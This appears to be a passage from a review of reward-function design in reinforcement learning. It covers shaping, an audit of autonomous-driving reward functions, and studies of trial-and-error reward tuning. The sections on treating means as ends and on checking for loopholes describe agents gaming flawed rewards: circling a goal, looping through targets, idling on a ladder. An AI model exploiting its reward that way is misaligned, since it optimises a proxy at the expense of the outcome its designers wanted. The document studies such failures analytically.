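In the earlier grid task, a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal let the agent collect reward by stepping back and forth. Suppose the designer instead keeps the true reward of −1 per step and sets the potential to minus the number of cells left to the goal. Without discounting, the shaping reward is 1 for a step toward the goal and −1 for a step away. From five cells away, every route to the goal collects 5 in shaping reward. A five-step route totals −5 + 5 = 0 and a nine-step route totals −9 + 5 = −4, so the shorter route still ranks higher.

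The potential has to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a crash or a time limit. This condition is easy to miss. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the last step gives a reward of 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second, so the second ranks higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

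The terms in the CARLA reward function all measure changes, so without discounting each one is a difference of potentials. If the designers had set these potentials to zero at the end of each drive, the crash, the parked car and the successful drive would all have had a return of 0. The ranking of the three therefore depends entirely on how each drive ends, which is acceptable in a true reward but would be a mistake in shaping.

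The proof also assumes an agent that stores a separate value for each state, which a neural network does not do. According to Knox, users often overlook this assumption. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one later method, meant to extend the guarantee by converting other shaping rewards into potentials, altered the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is safe in every task. Other shaping may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires some knowledge of the task.

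Knox advises designers to write an aligned reward function without shaping, add any shaping as a separate function, and plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the return with shaping rises while the return without it falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task. Keeping the functions separate also lets the designer give them different discount factors.

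### Thirteen of nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers shaped their rewards, four did not, and two were arguable. Eight of the 13 are focus papers, and none of these separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee. Toromanoff and colleagues acknowledged using shaping. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) also acknowledged it, and was the only paper to discuss its drawbacks. The table gives one example of shaping from each paper.

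| Focus paper | What the shaping encourages | Acknowledges shaping | Reports return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy 2017 | Staying out of the opposite lane | No | No |
| Jaritz 2018 | Staying near the center of the road | Yes | No |
| Liang 2018 | Staying out of the opposite lane | No | No |
| Chen 2019 | Steering straight | No | Yes |
| Huegle 2019 | Not changing lanes | No | Yes |
| Min 2019 | Overtaking | No | No |
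| Toromanoff 2020 | Staying near the center of the lane | Yes | No |
| Wang 2020 | Keeping away from other vehicles | No | Yes |

Reward functions in papers outside the focus group penalized crossing a lane boundary, drifting sideways on a race track, and hesitating at a stop sign when it was the car's turn to go. One penalized having the turn signal on, which could teach a car not to signal.

Only the two focus papers without shaping, by Isele and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, rank the crash below the parked car. The other seven would fail this test even without the shaping terms in the table, because their rankings depend mainly on rewards for distance and speed.

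The counts depend on judgment, because readers must guess what each term is for when a paper never states its true reward. Knox and colleagues describe two cases they found arguable. In one, a penalty for leaving the center of the lane applied to a low-level controller that only had to follow a lane chosen by another part of the system. In the other, a reward for keeping right matched the traffic law of some US states but not others.

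Other classifications can be questioned in the same way. Knox and colleagues count obeying the law as an outcome, yet they treat the penalty for driving in the opposite lane as shaping, even though doing so is usually illegal. They also treat Chen and colleagues' penalty for steering as shaping, but not Cai and colleagues' penalty for accelerating, although both could stand for passenger comfort. If staying out of the opposite lane counted as an outcome, up to two papers would leave the list, which could reduce the total to 11. If both arguable cases counted as shaping, the total would be 15. Accepting comfort as the reason for penalties on steering and lane changes could bring the total below 11. The finding that none of the eight focus papers separated shaping from true reward is firmer, because it depends less on how one reads each term.

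### Good driving that costs points

A reward term based on driving advice that is usually right still applies when the advice is wrong. For example, Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a driver or pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Huegle and colleagues subtract 0.01 for a lane change, the same as for driving 1% below the desired speed for one two-second step. Such a small penalty would rarely change a decision. The audit checks only whether a reward function includes shaping, so this one fails along with others whose shaping is much stronger.

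Toromanoff and colleagues penalize leaving the planned path more heavily. A car one meter to the side of the path loses 0.25 at every 0.1-second step. If it moves over a meter to give a cyclist more room, it loses 1 point in 0.4 seconds, as much as the penalty for ending the episode in a crash. A crash also ends all later rewards, so the reward function still strongly favors avoiding one. But it favors passing the cyclist more closely too.

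In Liang and colleagues' reward function, shaping can even make hitting a pedestrian score higher than swerving to avoid one. The penalty for being in the opposite lane is 100 per step, or 1,000 per second, while hitting a pedestrian incurs a single penalty of 100 and ends the drive. If a car at 60 km/h can avoid a pedestrian only by spending two seconds in the opposite lane, the undiscounted penalty for the swerve is 2,000. The car also receives 600 per second for its speed, so without discounting, swerving scores higher if the drive lasts at least another 3.2 seconds. The agent, however, learned with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The penalty for the swerve is then 878 and all further driving at 60 km/h is worth at most 600, so swerving scores at most −278, compared with −100 for hitting the pedestrian.

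True outcomes can also conflict. A penalty for fuel discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would prevent a collision. But Knox and colleagues argue that people care about both fuel and collisions. If the weights are right, an agent will trade one for the other only when the drive as a whole gets better. Staying centered in the lane has no value of its own. It usually goes with good driving, but not always, so an agent can collect more reward for it while the drive gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

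The reply holds only if the weights are right. The small collision penalties in these papers measure a true outcome but still produce bad rankings.

### Treating a means as an end

A small amount of shaping can do as much damage as a large amount. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a task in which even slightly rewarding a useful intermediate step leads to the worst possible behavior.

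The task never ends and has three states. From the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. A success takes it to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and from there it can continue to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common or the instrumental state. Always moving on earns the highest average reward, which is what people want.

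The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V*, up to a change of scale and a constant shift:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here c is positive, and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The next table applies this definition with M = 20, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, measuring value relative to the common state.

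| | Common state | Instrumental state | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Mixture with 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

An agent that always moves on averages 0.19 per step in true reward and 0.21 under the mixture. An agent that stays in the instrumental state forever scores higher under the mixture, averaging 0.96, but its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

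They identify two properties that make a task vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They find a similar pattern in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. A reward function learned from human feedback rewarded the agent for being near success, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

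Such a reward function can arise without deliberate shaping. A common way to learn rewards is to ask people which of two short pieces of behavior they prefer and to assume that they compare only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider how promising the final state is, this method can learn the value instead of the reward. Their proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from the same state, with enough comparisons to link all the states.

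Potential-based shaping can use the same knowledge safely. If the potential is the value, the agent gains 18.6 when it enters the instrumental state, gains nothing more for staying there, and loses the bonus when it returns to the common state. The mixture fails because it adds the value to the reward again at every step.

### Checking for loopholes

The agent on the ladder had found a loophole, behavior that raises the return while making performance worse in the designer's judgment. Researchers often call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that using either term blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward function. In many known loopholes, the agent travels in loops. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles around it. In a boat-racing game, an agent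 that earned points for hitting targets kept circling through the same ones and never finished the lap.

The loophole check starts from the behavior of a trained agent:

1. Look for a pattern of undesirable behavior.
2. Take a trajectory that contains it, and make a second version with the smallest change that removes it.
3. Compute both returns.
4. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. If it has the lower return, the agent has probably optimized poorly.

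This is the ranking test applied to a pair of trajectories from the agent's own behavior. Keeping the change small ensures that any difference in return comes from the behavior being tested.

Wang and colleagues' reward function can illustrate the calculation. It pays 7.5 points per second when no other vehicle is within 20 meters. Suppose an agent drove an empty 1-kilometer route at 30 km/h when the designer wanted 60. The agent chooses its own desired speed, so it loses nothing for going slowly:

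| | 30 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 120 s | 60 s |
| Distance from other vehicles | 900 | 450 |
| Arrival | 100 | 100 |
| **Return** | **1,000** | **550** |

The slow drive has the higher return, even with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 (about 555 against 394), so dawdling is a loophole. Nothing in the audit suggests that the trained agent drove this way, but the reward function encourages it.

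The only learned loophole that Knox and colleagues report comes from Jaritz and colleagues, whose agent played a rally game. An earlier reward function for racing, based on speed and heading, did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, since the rail runs in the same direction as the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

R = v (cos α − d)

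Here v is the speed and α is the angle between the car's heading and the road. In a comparison on one track, the reward functions with a distance penalty reduced collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometer, while the average speed fell from 106 to 91 km/h.

The new term also discouraged good racing. Fast drivers cut to the inside of a bend, but Jaritz and colleagues observed that "the car will always try to remain in the track center". The check compares a lap in the center with one that is identical except that the car takes the inside of a bend. Without discounting, the speed term rewards only distance, so the faster inside line earns nothing extra from it. That line also loses reward for leaving the center, so its return is lower than the slower line's.

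The reward function is only part of the explanation. Jaritz and colleagues also say that their network lacked the anticipation a driver needs to prepare for a bend. They tried a version of the reward that penalized distance from the center only when the car was off the road, which would have left it free to cut corners. This version performed worst of the three with a distance penalty. They suggest this is probably because a penalty that stays at zero anywhere on the road gives the learning algorithm less guidance.

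Knox and colleagues found no blatant, catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suggest that designers would have noticed and removed any while tuning their reward functions by trial and error. Subtler loopholes are more likely to survive, because a car does not look broken when it drives somewhat worse than it could. The audit also relied on what the papers reported about their agents, so it could miss bad behavior that nobody described.

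*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes the manual search as impractical in a domain as complex as driving and calls for automatic validation. The arithmetic for a pair of trajectories is easy, but the right pair is hard to find among countless traffic situations. The review suggests starting with existing tools that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios. These tools could supply situations an auditor might not think to test, such as the swerve around a pedestrian.

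## Finding outcomes that are missing or counted twice

A reward function can lack a term that it needs, as well as contain shaping terms that do not belong in it. If two drives differ only in an outcome that no term measures, they have the same return, and the agent has no reason to choose the better one. Knox and colleagues quote Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wrote that leaving out an outcome "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. For example, a car may accelerate and brake harshly if its reward function rewards progress but has no term for the passenger's experience.

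To run the check, an auditor lists the outcomes that matter and looks for a term in the reward function that measures each one. The audit's list for driving has eight: progress toward the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last covers other road users, pollution, the climate and the public body that maintains the roads.

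The reward functions in all ten focus papers omit at least one outcome. The most common terms cover time, collisions and progress, and Isele and colleagues' reward function consists of these three. Under the audit's assumptions, a smooth crossing and a jerky one that both take four seconds have the same return, 0.8. The CARLA reward function has no term for time, so without discounting a 1-kilometer trip earns 1,000 for distance whether it takes one minute or five.

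Knox and colleagues call this exercise "highly subjective", because they never define the eight outcomes mathematically. For example, Cai and colleagues penalize acceleration and time, which together might stand in for fuel. The acceleration penalty might also stand in for comfort, though it misses jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and the fright caused by late braking. The overall result depends less on such judgments than on which outcomes are listed, since none of the ten reward functions has a direct term for fuel or wear. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, since an agent that only decides when to cross an intersection has little influence on wear.

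Official performance measures would not fill the gaps. California requires companies to report how many miles their self-driving cars cover per disengagement, which is when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Miles per collision and miles per fatality are also used. Each measure covers only two of the eight outcomes, distance and one kind of failure. A safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but adds disengagements, so miles per collision can rise while miles per disengagement falls.

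### Outcomes counted twice

Knox and colleagues illustrate the check for redundant terms with a reward function that has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count the damage to the car in a crash, but neither can just be removed, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and other property, and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears the car out.

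Double counting can change which accident ranks as worse. Suppose a car must either scrape a wall, which causes $5,000 of damage to the car, or knock over a cyclist, which causes $8,000 of injuries and leaves the car unmarked:

| | Scrape the wall | Hit the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, including damage to the car | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Repair penalty | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Total penalty** | **10,000** | **8,000** |

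The car should scrape the wall, but the reward function favors hitting the cyclist. The fix is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, and then drop the penalty for damage to the car because the repair penalty already counts it.

The audit does not include a count of driving papers with redundant terms, but one possible case involves discounting. Isele and colleagues subtracted 0.01 per step and trained the agent with γ = 0.99, so the return it learned from counted delay about twice. An extra step before arrival subtracts 0.01 directly and also reduces the reward of 1 for arrival by 1%, which is another 0.01.

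### Why a missing term is hard to add

Knox and colleagues tried to write terms for three of their eight outcomes and ran into trouble with each. For progress, the obvious candidate is the share of the route covered, the same measure that caps the total reward for progress at 1. Each step earns

(remaining route before the step − remaining route after it) / length of the whole route

(The article prints the two remaining distances in the opposite order, which would make a complete trip total −1.) Now compare two ride services. One always stops exactly halfway. The other reaches the destination on half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off:

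- Always halfway: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Half the trips completed: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The term scores the two services equally, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. Any reward that gives a fixed amount per meter has the same flaw. Rewarding only arrival would distinguish the two services, but it would treat every other stopping place as equally useless. The value of a stopping place depends on the passenger's plans. Someone on the way to a drugstore for urgent medicine loses far more by stopping short than someone who wants a snack, and the car seldom has information about those plans.

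A reward term for obeying the law could add up the penalties for breaking it, but fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possible prison time have no obvious common unit. The penalties also leave out how a violation affects other people, including the police. If the designer adds those effects, they may overlap with the collision term. Someone also has to encode the traffic law of every region where the car will drive.

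Passengers could rate their rides, but self-reports are biased and constant surveys are a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers use the service again. That would be less intrusive, but people also return to a service because it is cheap, so repeat use does not measure the passenger's experience alone.

Effects on others are easier to include when a planner already estimates risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners that account for only the car's own risk with planners that account for everyone's. The car could lower the risk to other road users by accepting slightly more risk itself. A reward function without a term for other people would never reward that tradeoff.

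If designers cannot add every missing outcome, they could penalize the agent's overall impact on its surroundings, as Amodei and colleagues propose. Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty may bring back the problems of shaping.

### Pricing every outcome in money

Even with a good measure for each outcome, the designer has to combine minutes, liters and injuries into one total. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of them in money. The return of a drive would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone it affects. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay.

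Governments already do this for deaths with the value of a statistical life, which they calculate by scaling up what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The audit cites the US figure for 2020, $11.6 million. The current edition of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), effective March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,420. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving ten minutes is worth $3.33, so under the reward function, saving those ten minutes would justify up to about a 1-in-4.3-million additional risk of death.

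Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained on a reward in money. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried one on a simulated truck that had to cover 2.2 kilometers of highway. The truck paid €0.50 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and €50 per hour for a driver. A collision, a near collision or leaving the road cost €1,000. Arrival earned €2.78, the expected cost of the trip plus 20%, for a profit of about 46 cents. The agent hardly learned to drive until the team multiplied the revenue by 36:

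| | Revenue as is | Revenue × 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 3.6% | 98.8% |
| Collided or left the road | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Average speed | 2.4 m/s | 18.2 m/s |
| Energy and driver cost per run | €6.88 | €3.58 |
| **Average profit at actual prices** | **−€37** | **−€9** |

The last row follows from the others and leaves out near collisions. By this measure, the agent trained on the inflated revenue made more money at actual prices than the agent trained on those prices. So the failure seems to lie in the learning, not the ranking. A profit of 46 cents gives an agent little to learn from when a mistake costs €1,000. In a second experiment, which used only actual costs and revenue, 2.5% of runs arrived. Dividing the driver and energy costs by the distance covered in each step raised this to 73%, but the rewards were then no longer in euros.

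Multiplying revenue by 36 also raised the collision risk that the reward function allows. If a truck left in the depot costs nothing, the indifference formula gives about 4,700 km per collision at actual prices and only 24 km after the multiplication. Both are far below the 112,000 km of a sober teenage driver, mainly because €1,000 is only the share of an insurance claim that the truck's owner pays. It leaves out losses to the insurer and anyone the truck hits, although the proposal is to count everyone. Without the multiplication, a price of about €24,000 per collision would give the teenager's figure.

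In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) later kept safety, driver cost and energy cost as three separate sums of money. They trained one agent to drive under many weightings of the three, so an operator can change the balance without retraining it. They argue that combining the three into one reward hides the trade-offs and forces engineers to tune weights by hand. Somebody still has to choose a weighting before the truck drives, however, and a collision still costs €1,000.

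Some people object to putting any price on life. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) notes that managers of nuclear plants weigh expected deaths against the cost of safety improvements, which requires comparable values for lives and money. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) restricts such conversion. The commission's rules put human life first when harm is unavoidable, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. Under any finite price, enough property damage would outweigh an injury. The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another. They are hard to apply to everyday driving, because every trip carries some risk and nobody proposes to stop all trips. The commission itself accepts unavoidable residual risks if automated driving reduces harm overall.

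A sum of money also does not show who bears the risk, so moving a danger from a passenger to a pedestrian leaves the total unchanged. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) therefore combines total risk with three other terms: one for equality, one for the person worst off, and one that gives less consideration to road users who are responsible for the risk. These terms account for fairness, but somebody again has to choose the weights. Willingness to pay raises a related problem because it depends on income. Using a single national figure avoids this for deaths, but a designer would need similar figures for comfort and delay.

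Agencies can also withdraw official prices. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a monetary value on lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, the agency said that its estimates had conveyed too much certainty and that it would still quantify emissions while it considered other methods. A designer who relied on these rules for the price of pollution would no longer have one. Leaving the term out would price the harm at zero, the error that the missing-outcome check is meant to catch.

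### From objectives to reward terms

In August 2026, Shi and Knox published a three-step procedure for choosing terms and weights without first finding a price for everything.

The first method is to list the task's objectives and keep asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then finds a way to measure each underlying objective, such as trip duration in seconds. The designer has to choose these measures carefully. One of the paper's examples measures "minimize collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk, but braking hard to avoid a pedestrian also raises both.

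In the second step, the designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. The designer then tries to select variables that cover every outcome that matters at the lowest cost. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. A variable with no causes in the graph is covered only if it is selected.

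Suppose the outcomes are injuries, repair costs and passenger discomfort. Crash severity causes injuries and repairs. Hard braking causes discomfort and wears out parts, which also leads to repairs. The cost of measurement is 3 for crash severity, 1 for hard braking, 8 for injuries, 2 for repairs and 5 for discomfort.

| Selected terms | Cost | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Crash severity | 3 | Injuries |
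| Crash severity, hard braking | 4 | All three |
| Crash severity, repairs, discomfort | 10 | All three |
| Injuries, repairs, discomfort | 15 | All three |

Crash severity alone does not cover repairs, because hard braking also causes them. Adding hard braking gives the minimum full cover and avoids the double counting in the 10-point selection, which has terms for both crashes and repairs. In larger graphs, Shi and Knox find the minimum cover with a standard network-flow algorithm, since a selection gives full cover exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to a required outcome.

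The method needs a complete and correct graph. If potholes also damage the car and the designer forgets them, the algorithm will wrongly report that the selection covers repairs. Shi and Knox's own treatment of loops can cause a serious error of this kind. They observe that trip time and collisions affect each other, but keep only the arrow from time to collisions because time can be measured first. If these were the only two variables, trip time alone would cover collisions, and the reward function with the fewest terms would have no collision term.

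Replacing effects with causes also conflicts with Knox's rule to measure outcomes instead of ways of achieving them. In the example, a penalty for hard braking replaces penalties for discomfort and wear, but it also applies when hard braking saves a life.

The third step sets the weights by asking people which of two invented drives they prefer. Suppose the reward function subtracts *a* for each minute and *b* for each hard braking. If someone prefers a 14-minute drive with no hard braking to a 10-minute drive with four, then *b* is greater than *a*. If they also prefer a 10-minute drive with one hard braking to a 13-minute drive with none, then *b* is less than 3*a*. Each further question narrows the range. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to n log(n/ε), where n is the number of terms and ε is the permitted error.

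Each question falls inside the remaining range, so the answers can never contradict one another, and the method can't detect a mistake. If the true ratio of *b* to *a* were 4, the second answer above would be wrong, and every later answer would move the estimate toward 3 without revealing the error.

The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. If harm grows with the square of impact speed, a term for speed would score one crash at 20 meters per second the same as two at 10, although the single crash does twice as much harm. Using squared speed fixes this, but the designer has to know in advance how harm grows with speed. Likewise, a term for the share of the route covered gives the same score to the service that always stops halfway and the one that cancels half its trips, whatever weight the term has. The designer would need another term to distinguish them, such as one for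 stranded passengers.

Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm finds the minimum-weight cover, and they take the limit on the number of questions from earlier work on optimization. They intend the procedure for people without expertise in reinforcement learning, but they report no test in which people used it or an agent learned from the result.

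## What tuning rewards by trial and error does

Under Shi and Knox's procedure, designers set the terms and weights before training any agent. But designers usually write a first version, train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward function, and repeat until they are satisfied. The audit checks for this trial-and-error reward design. Eight driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight had started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove well enough. When a paper doesn't explain where its reward function came from, Knox and colleagues suspect the same process.

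### Why tuning is a warning

A reward function is part of the problem that a learning algorithm tries to solve, so a designer who changes it because an algorithm learned badly is changing the problem to suit that algorithm. The resulting reward function may still be sound. The eight tuned reward functions include those of Isele and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues, the only two in the audit that rank the crash below the parked car. Tuning by trial and error therefore counts only as a warning in the audit.

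The main worry is that the designer will overfit the reward function to the one algorithm, simulator and training length used to test it, then use it under untested conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect, for example, that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. In the earlier grid task with a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal, a briefly trained agent might walk to the goal, and the designer would approve the reward function. Only a longer run would show that stepping back and forth earns more.

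Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning:

- The designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution.
- The designer may change the true reward after learning something about what the task requires. Someone who watches a car brake violently may realize that passenger comfort has no term, and add one.

If a designer lowers the collision penalty in the true reward because the agent won't move, the change fits neither description. It makes learning easier, but the designer has learned nothing new about how bad collisions are.

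In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning reward functions by trial and error. Three of the audit's five authors later worked on *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which includes a survey of 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. Eighteen had judged a reward function by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories, as the audit's ranking test does. Fifteen had started from a reward function someone else had written, so one project's tuning can carry over into another.

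### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments on a small task from earlier research, which Muslimani and colleagues also used later. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

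The goal is to maximize the true metric, which is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and go back to the water.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might shape the reward by also giving the agent some reward for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat. The four numbers cannot depend on where the agent is, which leaves much less room for shaping than in a driving reward.

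### Reward functions that suit one setting

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by comparing two reward functions. Write M(r, D) for the average true score of agents that learn from reward function r in a set of learning settings D, where a setting is an algorithm, its parameters and an environment. Then r₁ is overfit to a narrow set D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

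The table shows the pattern for two of their reward functions. It gives the approximate number of steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes, averaged over 1,000 runs. The learning rate controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates.

| Reward function | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 54,000 | 76,000 |
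| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 87,000 | 77,000 | 82,000 |

A designer who tested only the lower learning rate would choose the first reward function, although the second does better across the two settings. But the first is just the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and reduced by 0.05, which gives [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither the scaling nor the shift affects the ranking of trajectories. A perfectly aligned reward function, which ranks all behavior correctly, can therefore still be overfit, because overfitting concerns how well an algorithm learns from the rewards.

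To measure how common the problem is, Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed some combinations that obviously reward the wrong behavior, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a value for every action in every state, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. Doing the same with three deep learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN, would have taken too long, so they compared all four algorithms on 107 reward functions that people wrote in their later experiment.

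For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the agents' true scores. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings put 56% of pairs of reward functions in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
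|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

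Knowing which reward functions work well in one setting is therefore almost no help in predicting which will work well in another. In one of the most extreme cases, agents with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. In another, with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes and A2C scored 107. Booth and colleagues had picked out this second case because the difference was so large. When they ran 30 more trials, the difference shrank, with DDQN scoring about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000.

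Two features of the experiment probably make the correlations look weaker than they are. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs lowers tau even if the underlying rankings agree. Comparing two batches of runs in the same setting would have shown the size of this effect, but none of the ten comparisons does this. Changing the discount factor also changes how a reward function ranks policies, so part of the difference between 0.99 and 0.5 comes from the task rather than the learning. The comparison of learning rates avoids the second problem, and its tau is still only 0.11.

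The results for the best reward functions are less discouraging. Booth and colleagues took the winner in each setting and tested it there against the top three from another setting. The original winner did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the disguised true metric. It had come first at a discount factor of 0.99, and in the repeat runs it did at least as well as the original winners at 0.8 and 0.5. Among the 107 human-written reward functions, the plain true metric was the best for both PPO and A2C. In this task, a reward function that encodes the goal directly is often a strong choice, although not the best in every setting.

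### What 30 designers did

In the second experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its parameters for the Hungry-Thirsty task. The participants thought aloud as they worked. They came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course. They received $40, with another $10 promised to the ten whose final choices trained the best agents.

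The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether that policy scored as well on the true metric as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. The table shows how many participants passed.

| | Food and water close together | Food and water far apart |
|---|---|---|
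| 6 × 6 grid | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| **All participants** | **25 of 30 (83%)** | **14 of 30 (47%)** |

The other 16 participants (53%) each submitted a reward function that failed when food and water were far apart. Even a perfect learning algorithm would have learned the wrong behavior from it.

Testing by trial and error can easily miss this fault. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and about a third of the time they landed in opposite corners, the harder layout. A participant who trained three agents, the minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing that layout.

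Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 28 of the 30 tried at least two. To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward function participants had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of the algorithms, an earlier attempt beat the final choice by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes (four steps per episode). Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) overfitted.

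This definition is generous because, with three algorithms and several earlier attempts, there are many chances for an earlier attempt to beat the final choice. The test also leaves out the algorithm and parameters that the participant had chosen, so it does not show that the final reward function was better in the setting where the participant tuned it. Under a stricter definition, which required an earlier attempt to beat the final choice on average across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted.

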